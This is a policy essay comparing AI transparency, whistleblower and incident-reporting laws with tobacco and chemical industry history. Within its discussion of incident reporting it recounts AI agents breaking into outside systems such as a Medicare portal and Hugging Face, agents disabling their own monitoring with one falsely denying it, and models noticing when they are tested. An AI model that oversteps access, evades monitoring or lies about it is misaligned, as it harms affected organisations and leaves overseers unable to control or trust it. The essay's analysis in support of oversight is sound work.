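Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can very effectively help a user make a biological weapon once the user gets past its safeguards. The company adds a filter that its testers think is easy to evade, then decides to release the model. Assume no American law forbids the release. A tester in California wants to warn the government.

California's general statute would not protect the tester, because she isn't reporting a violation. SB 53 probably would, because managing this kind of risk is her job, biological weapons are on the law's list, and more than 50 deaths are easy to imagine. She could report the risk to the state attorney general. An engineer who had read the same results but did not work on safety would probably have no protection for the same report, and neither would a contractor. If the model gave expert help with conventional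 explosives instead, the tester might lose her protection, because explosives are not on the list.

In the EU the release might be unlawful, since the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, a tester in Dublin who had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach could report it to the company or the authorities, and could go public if the danger was imminent. The employer would then have to show that any later dismissal had another cause. The directive would do little for the tester in California, who would normally have to sue in an American court.

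Under the federal bill, the tester, the engineer and the contractor could all warn a regulator or a member of Congress if they reasonably believed that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this phrase, because it lets the company point to any response, however weak, and because the whistleblower may have to establish both the danger and the failure. They overstate the problem somewhat, since the tester would need only a reasonable belief that the filter was inadequate, not proof. But nobody knows yet what a court would consider an appropriate response, and she would have to decide whether to speak up before finding out.

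The federal bill would not protect any of them who went to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues would allow that when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

The bill might also leave a large part of her losses uncovered. If she earned $300,000 a year, spent one year out of work and lost $1.7 million in shares, double back pay would bring her $600,000. She would still be $1.4 million worse off if the court refused to count the shares. The bill's general language on damages may cover them, but Sayidali and colleagues want it to say so explicitly, because a court might call the value of private shares speculative.

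### Making the agreement itself a violation

The federal bill would protect employees only after they had spoken. SB 53 acts earlier by forbidding frontier developers to adopt contracts that would stop covered staff from making protected reports. Outside its narrow scope, an employee deciding whether to speak still has to guess whether a court will uphold the NDA. If she thinks there is a 30% chance it will, and she has $1.7 million at stake, her expected loss is about $510,000 before legal fees. Few people would take that gamble, even with the odds in their favour. Under the federal bill, the company would lose nothing by including a clause that turned out to be void.

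American securities law forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC adopted this prohibition, Rule 21F-17, under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. A company can break the rule just by imposing an agreement that would discourage such reports, even if it never enforces the agreement and nobody stays silent. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

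In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC that the company's NDAs violated this rule. But the rule protects reports about securities, so a warning that a model could help build a weapon would qualify only if the company had also done something like mislead investors about the danger.

Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, with fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Such fines would give a company's lawyers a reason to delete a doubtful clause before anyone signed it. The rule would help the DeepMind researchers less, because they want to speak to the public. If it protected only reports to officials, Google could keep a lifetime ban on public criticism and add a sentence exempting those reports.

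### The employers' case for confidentiality

AI companies need to keep some information from rivals and attackers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's methods, or even its model weights, by hiring someone who had access to them. If staff passed confidential material to outsiders whenever they thought it right, a company would also find it hard to give many people access to its most sensitive work, including the safety staff who most need it.

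These are good arguments for NDAs, but they don't justify a lifetime ban on criticism based on public facts, because such criticism reveals no secrets to rivals or attackers. An employer may fear that people will believe unfair criticism from a former insider, but it can respond publicly.

Confidential reporting to the government addresses most of the employers' concerns. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a designated office or hotline with experience handling sensitive information. Employees would know where to report, and companies would have less reason to fear that a report would reach competitors.

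Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, but does not itself extend that immunity to warnings about dangers that break no law. A company might therefore argue that the tester broke trade-secret law by giving its confidential results to a regulator, and so lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject this argument, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

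## Laws that make AI developers report and submit to audit

A whistleblower law produces evidence only if an employee risks speaking out. Three American states and the European Union now also require developers themselves to report, much as section 8(e) of TSCA requires chemical companies to.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act that March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the EU, the AI Act sets broad duties, and a Code of Practice spells out how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety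 chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the laws apply to developers based anywhere if people in those states can use their models.

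AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give the full texts of the state laws. Their main terms compare with the EU's as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
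| Computing threshold | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
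| Outside check | None | None | Yearly audit | External evaluators for most new models |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, so California's maximum fine would be less than an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum for the same developer would be $300 million. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. All three states also apply these fines only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face the fine.

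### Test results

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company can have to report an alarming result from an unfinished rat study within 30 days. The state AI laws set no such deadline for reporting an alarming result from a model test. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month after the release, it generally doesn't have to tell the public until its next release, unless its own safety framework commits it to disclose sooner.

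That framework is a plan the developer must write, publish and follow, and the developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes under that plan. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the promises in it are more reliable than those in a press release. The risk of a fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise fewer tests.

The EU requires more before release. The Code's signatories must send the European AI Office a report on a model's risks, including evaluation results, and bring in independent external evaluators unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, far longer than the UK's AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

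### Models that stay inside the company

California and New York require the public report only when a developer releases a model, so a model that only the developer's staff use doesn't need one. A large developer must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made information from these assessments public, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

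A summary gives a regulator something to ask about, which the EPA lacked on PFOA in the 1980s. But an accurate summary can still leave out how uncertain the company is, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although its framework must at least describe how it assesses the risks of internal use.

EU law is less clear about internal models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The European Commission may disagree. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations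 of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical terms. A developer must report any theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that kills or injures someone. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in SB 53's whistleblower clause. If a model deceives the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, the developer must report this only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

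In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal without authorisation. The Australian government learned of this only in September, at least 63 days later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report it, because there was no sign of physical harm or deception. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped either, because it covers the same narrow set of incidents.

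Even if the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to an emergency office in California. That office can pass reports to other American officials but has no duty to warn a foreign government. None of the state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, though that organisation is probably best placed to limit the damage.

The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California said this did not meet the reporting threshold either (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

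Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found no attempt at concealment. The incidents therefore seem to fit none of SB 53's categories of reportable incidents, which would make the disclosures voluntary under that law.

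OpenAI disclosed its agents' misbehaviour in batches, including six cases that CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June. SB 53 probably did not require these disclosures either, because it never requires a company to publish an incident. If OpenAI also had to file a confidential report on any of them, the public would not know.

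A later case comes closer to the legal threshold. On October 20, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert monitoring, but this agent may have lied only after weakening the monitoring. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does, just as DuPont decided for itself whether its water results were reportable.

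The public therefore learned about most of these incidents because the companies chose to publish them. That is to their credit, but a company can stop publishing at any time, and outsiders cannot tell which cases it has left out.

The EU's categories are broader. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody dies. The American states ask for a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whereas the Code also requires a root cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions might have been reportable under these rules if the research exemption didn't apply. Both happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August.

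### What the public sees

The EPA's normal policy is to publish substantial-risk reports with the confidential parts removed, but the state AI laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public instead gets a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, starting on January 1 of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's first report could truthfully list no critical incidents for the year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, if nothing else met the definition.

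California's legislators justified the secrecy by finding that releasing these reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, as it does for the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

Developers can also redact the documents they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. These requirements would not have helped readers of METR's report on Anthropic, because no law required anyone to publish it. No state official has to review whether a redaction is justified, whereas the EPA must review many trade-secret claims. In the EU, the AI Office receives the full model reports, but the Code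 requires signatories to publish only summarised versions, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who looks for omissions

Neither California nor New York specifically assigns anyone to check that a developer's reports are complete, although New York's new office can write rules that require more information. Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it publishes. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, and that this may have broken California's SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such comparisons can reveal a missing document, but not a bad result from a test that the company never mentioned.

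California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

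By mid-October OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter as many cases. The two counts may use different definitions, since an agent can misbehave without escaping control and an escape may be too trivial to publish. The court has also not yet tested the allegations. But if the figure is right, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about far more incidents than it told the public, and SB 53's definition may not have required it to report any of them.

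### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires routine audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company still picks its auditor, so the auditor has some of the same reasons to be lenient that Industrial Bio-Test had.

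The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to cut agents off from the internet during hacking tests, but fails to do so for one model. The auditor should report this as a material deviation. But if the framework contains no such promise, the auditor may have nothing to report, however risky the tests are.

The Act also leaves unclear whether the audit covers incident reporting, where omissions are hardest for outsiders to spot. It requires an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks and risk summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A later clause, on federal laws that could substitute for the Act, implies that legislators thought the audit covered both sections.

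Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company decides what to redact, and the state receives the same redacted copy. Officials can ask for access, but the Act gives them no right to the redacted passages, so they could be in the same position as Liam Byrne's committee in Britain. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so it would still exist during that time if a court needed it.

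A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment removed it. The technology industry also strongly opposed Illinois's bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition.

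### Evidence in the US government's hands

The federal government now holds test evidence of its own. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Crowell & Moring, the order left the director of the National Security Agency to set the training compute threshold for covered models. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it did not let return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that one analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

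By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some test results would help attackers, but that doesn't obviously justify hiding which models the government tests, which dangers it looks for, or how bad a result must be to delay a release. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a model on the market passed a demanding test or an easy one.

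### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator with that power could presumably refuse approval until it had seen the test results it wanted.

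The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, these evaluators would not need an invitation. A developer would also find it harder to end a line of inquiry partway through, as Anthropic did with METR's check on its computing power. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after critics objected, the company called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Depending on the final wording, the law could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

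## Where the comparison holds and which remedies carry over

Chemical and tobacco companies kept evidence from the public by avoiding tests that might produce unwelcome results, keeping outsiders away from the data, withholding findings and silencing staff. AI developers have the power to do all four, but their conduct has differed from one to another.

| Point of control | Tobacco and chemicals | AI | What the AI evidence shows so far |
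|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | The tobacco research council avoided the main question | Anthropic cut short METR's check on its computing power | Ordinary control by the company |
| Repeating the tests | Anyone could test cigarettes, but employers held vinyl chloride workers' medical records | Developers decide who may test a model without safeguards | Ordinary secrecy, with some openness |
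| Publishing results | The vinyl chloride secrecy pledge; DuPont's silence on PFOA in blood | Voluntary risk reports and incident disclosures; heavy redaction of METR's evidence | Openness about conclusions, secrecy about evidence, and one lawsuit alleging deception |
| Speaking | The agreements that bound DeNoble and Wigand | OpenAI's exit papers; Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism | Contracts that could conceal evidence, but no known hidden result |

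Anthropic stopped METR's check before METR had reached a finding, so the company did not hide one. It also publishes its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how it allocates computing power, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from inside the company, but until they do, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of them.

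Even favoured testers see only part of the evidence. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes access that sounds almost complete, while *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Both accounts can be right, since few employees of a large company can see everything.

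The terms for publication have improved, but they were poor to begin with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company used such a veto, readers would never learn that the review existed. For its November report, METR could at least announce what was missing.

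The contracts are the closest match with tobacco. They show that AI companies sought the power to silence critics, although there is no known test result that stayed secret because of them. A contract that succeeded in silencing someone would leave little evidence of what it hid, so the lack of a known case is only weak reassurance.

### How AI differs

Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product caused disease, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the company's periodic reports but came to think that they reveal alarming information Anthropic did not have to disclose. His praise assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't check. Still, no cigarette company published anything comparable in the 1960s.

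Much of the risk from AI is still in the future. Doctors in the 1950s could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers without data from tobacco companies. Death records can't show whether next year's AI model will escape human control, so outsiders depend more on what developers find in their own tests. In this respect vinyl chloride and PFOA are better comparisons than cigarettes, because for years few people outside the companies had the evidence of harm.

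Evidence of risk is harder to interpret for AI than for chemicals, where Maltoni could count tumours. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A developer may therefore have no clear proof of danger to hide, but it can still withhold ambiguous results that other scientists would interpret differently.

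Late disclosure is also less useful for AI, because models change within months. DuPont's 1981 blood data were still useful when they reached the EPA twenty years later, because the same chemical was still in the water. A twenty-year-old test of an AI model would be mostly of historical interest. For the same reason, AI developers' old secrets need less protection.

Finally, some AI evidence could help attackers. Nobody could have done much harm with Philip Morris's rat studies, but a tested method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly argue that developers can publish general accounts of a risk, especially one already demonstrated in other models, but should give the details of a specific flaw to those who can fix it before publishing them. This justifies delaying publication for a fairly small class of evidence.

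The case for disclosure is in one respect stronger for AI than for tobacco. A smoker who learns the risks can quit, but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

### What the California report takes from history

Bommasani and colleagues look for moments when better evidence could have changed a decision. For tobacco, they examine the first warning labels. Cigarette companies lobbied for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Regulators settled for that line, so smokers learned little of what the companies knew.

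Their second industry is energy. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel use and played down climate concerns, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

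The energy industry is in one way a better comparison for AI than tobacco is, because the oil companies' evidence was a forecast. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should draw on AI developers' expertise but have outsiders verify the developers' claims. They argue that independent assessment could have led to better climate policy. This argument is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, the oil companies' findings agreed with those of academics, so governments already had the science. Governments did not know that the industry privately accepted it. Independent assessment could do more for AI, where outsiders often have no comparable evidence.

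The California report cites pesticides, building codes and seat belts to show that regulation need not ruin an industry. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and carmakers survived. But anyone can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. Pesticides are closer to AI because manufacturers supply the safety data, and their history is less encouraging. American regulators accepted Industrial Bio-Test's invalid studies for years. However, they also received the nine brain studies that were missing from the European files, so the American system had strengths too.

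### Critics who see a familiar strategy

Some critics think AI companies already behave much as tobacco companies did. Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of ‘Big Tobacco and Big Pharma’* (2026) describes an academic study of 100 news stories published around four global AI events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 examples of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests. Common examples included the argument that regulation stifles innovation and contentious interpretations of privacy and copyright law.

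The count shows that such tactics are easy to find, but not how common they are, because reporters seek out conflict and a single story can contain several examples. It also provides little evidence about concealment, because a company can lobby hard against a law while being honest about its test results.

Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, accepts that AI leaders' warnings set them apart from tobacco executives, but offers a cynical explanation for those warnings. By stressing how dangerous and difficult AI is, the leaders may persuade regulators that only their companies can manage it.

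Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies instead talk about extinction, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and praised American companies' voluntary rules. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

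This order of events fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Politicians had other reasons to soften the Act, and Kayser-Bril thinks it unlikely that the companies agreed on the strategy in secret. The article also treats loss of control as something from films, but three months after it appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

But Kayser-Bril makes a stronger case about what the warnings leave out. SB 53 reserves its special whistleblower protections for catastrophic risks, so they probably don't cover warnings about chatbots that worsen psychosis. A company that sincerely worries about extinction can still benefit from a law that doesn't address the harm it causes now.

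Kayser-Bril also mentions a trial in March 2026 in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, both build frontier models. This suggests that technology companies, like tobacco companies, cast doubt on the evidence when someone seeks compensation for an alleged injury. How AI developers respond to such claims will be a better test of the tobacco comparison than their warnings about the future.

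### A duty to report dangerous results

The reporting duty in section 8(e) of TSCA worked when a finding was plain and reporting it did the company little harm. 3M promptly reported its rat results in 1981, and the EPA's amnesty later brought in more than 10,000 overdue studies and reports. The duty failed when a company with a valuable product could decide for itself that a finding didn't have to be reported, as DuPont did.

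American AI laws share this weakness, but lawmakers could choose reporting triggers that are easier to recognise than a "materially higher" catastrophic risk. They could require a developer to report whenever its model entered an outside computer system without permission, even if the intrusion hurt nobody, and to tell the system's owner. The developer and the regulator could also agree in advance on a worrying test score. If a model reached that score, the developer would have to report it within days, whether or not it planned to release the model.

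The penalty also has to be large enough to influence a developer's decisions. If a developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. At the same odds, the EU's maximum fine would have an expected cost of $30 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

Britain is still considering what to require. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the AI minister which reporting rules covered incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

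The most serious objection to a broader duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports and fall behind, as the EPA did, but the number of AI reports looks manageable. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, the figure in California's complaint for OpenAI's testing, a regulator would receive 400 reports a year. The EPA expects 552 a year from chemical companies. An AI regulator would need funding for enough technical staff to read the reports.

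A reporting duty might also discourage companies from looking for danger. This is less of a problem for hacking or biology, where developers want to know what their models can do. It is a bigger problem for emotional dependence, which a developer could easily choose not to measure, so the law would also have to require some tests.

### Secrecy claims that need reasons and expire

In 1994, the EPA proposed that companies justify many secrecy claims when they make them and that claims lapse unless renewed. *TSCA §14-Protection of Confidential Information* recounts that industry strongly opposed the plan and that the agency never completed it. Congress adopted both ideas in 2016, and the EPA has since rejected claims in whole or in part in more than 4,000 cases. AI developers' redaction rights are new, so they may be easier to reform now than after companies have relied on them for decades.

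METR's report on Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, illustrates how the chemical rules might work for AI. Suppose a law like section 14 of TSCA had applied to the report, and Anthropic had filed its secrecy claims on the day of publication.

**Does the report count as a safety study?** TSCA generally doesn't protect the confidentiality of studies of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, or of the data behind them. Anthropic could argue that METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research, not the effects of a product. An AI law would need to define safety studies more broadly, for example as any assessment of whether a model, or the way a company builds models, could lead to serious harm.

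If the rule for chemical companies applied to Anthropic, it would have to certify that disclosure was likely to cause it substantial competitive harm and that rivals could not readily work the information out. White's letter to the British committee gave one general reason for all the redactions. EPA warns in *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* that "bare assertions" of competitive loss are not enough and asks for facts specific to each case, though a company can reuse the same explanation for similar claims.

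The chemical rules have no specific exemption from disclosure for evidence that would help attackers or speed up a dangerous race. An AI law should include both exemptions, but require developers to explain which one applies to each passage they withhold.

**What would a reviewer allow?** Nobody outside METR and Anthropic has described the removed material in detail, so any ruling here is a guess:

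| What Anthropic removed | Likely ruling | What readers would get |
|---|---|---|
| Details of possible bottlenecks | Mostly justified, since they could reveal how Anthropic trains its models | The general type of bottleneck, such as chips or data |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Justified for methods, but less so for a growth rate | A range now and the exact figure later |
| Key intermediate measures | Justified only where a measure reveals a method | The other measures, exact or as ranges |
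| Forecasts for future models | Justified until the model comes out | The forecast, which they could compare with the real result |

The chemical rules as written would change the middle column. They protect details of manufacturing processes without requiring a justification, and that protection does not expire automatically. This is tolerable for chemicals because a process is usually separate from a toxicity result. METR's assessment studied how Anthropic builds its models, so the same exemption could cover almost all of it.

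The last column is based on the chemical rules on generic names and on publishing production volumes as ranges. METR's table of missing evidence already does part of this by describing what is missing, but readers would learn far more from a range than from a description.

Under TSCA's 90-day limit for reviewing confidentiality claims, the reviewer would have until February 3, 2027 to decide. If the reviewer rejected a claim, Anthropic would have 30 days to sue, so readers might see the withheld passage by March 5. Under TSCA, a claim stands if the reviewer misses the deadline. An AI law could instead require that ranges be released automatically at the deadline, with only the exact figures withheld.

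For information other than chemical names, the EPA checks only every fourth submission. If a developer filed five reports and each had an independent one in four chance of review, the chance that the reviewer would check none of them is

$$0.75^5 \approx 24\%.$$

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could simply check every report.

A one-year limit on secrecy seems more sensible for AI than the ten years allowed for chemicals, which would keep the evidence hidden until November 2036. Brundage and colleagues no longer count a model as frontier once it falls a year behind the best. Anthropic could ask for another year if it gave new reasons. It could keep a method secret if the method still gave it a real advantage, but it would have to disclose a forecast for a model already on sale.

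Under TSCA, state governments can receive secret information if they agree to protect it, and a court can order its release. The law gives no such right to foreign parliaments, so it would not help a committee like Liam Byrne's. An AI law could give legislative committees confidential access, which is what Byrne asked Anthropic for.

The hardest problem is choosing the reviewer. An office that collected the secrets of every leading developer would attract spies, and it would need experts whom those developers want to hire. The reviewer could work on the company's premises and take no copies, as Illinois will allow for auditors. Evaluators could also make a first judgement about redactions. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and discussed what the company planned to remove. But in a review of another Anthropic report that year,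 METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence. A law could require every review to consider that question.

Developers will object that disclosure helps competitors. The chemical industry's lawyers made a similar case in Chemical Regulation Reporter, warning that disclosure would discourage innovation and drive jobs abroad. A partial answer for AI is that secrecy slows the spread of safety work as well as capabilities. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing such details privately is legally and socially difficult.

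Stricter rules could also make companies less willing to let evaluators in. This may be a good reason to keep the rules modest as long as embedded assessments are voluntary, but it is a much weaker reason where the law requires an audit.

### Laboratory rules and audits

Good Laboratory Practice made it harder to invent results because inspectors could trace a reported number back to a particular animal. Keeping such records should be easier for AI because software can log every prompt, setting and answer. A developer that preserves a model's weights can also repeat a doubtful test on exactly the same model, which is impossible with an animal that has died.

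The developer would write down the model version, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before testing began, and would keep every run, including abandoned ones. Keeping every run matters most, because an inspector who saw only one clean result would find nothing wrong with it. The developer could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with the regulator on the day of the test, so that later edits could be detected.

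Rats in a toxicology study don't know they are being tested, but Bommasani and colleagues report that AI models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. A test may therefore understate the harm a model would do in ordinary use. In that case, even complete records would show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

Cotra's more basic objection to audits is that an auditor needs a standard to check against, and nobody yet agrees on how to show that a model is safe from loss of control. Cotra would rather see investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and notice if a company had hired a lenient one.

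This is a strong argument against treating a clean audit as proof of safety, but a weaker one against rules for record-keeping. Good Laboratory Practice never settled which dose of a chemical was safe, but it made the raw data available to people who wanted to argue about it. The Illinois audit could do something similar if auditors checked whether a developer had reported every test, as well as whether it had kept its own promises.

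### Research money at arm's length

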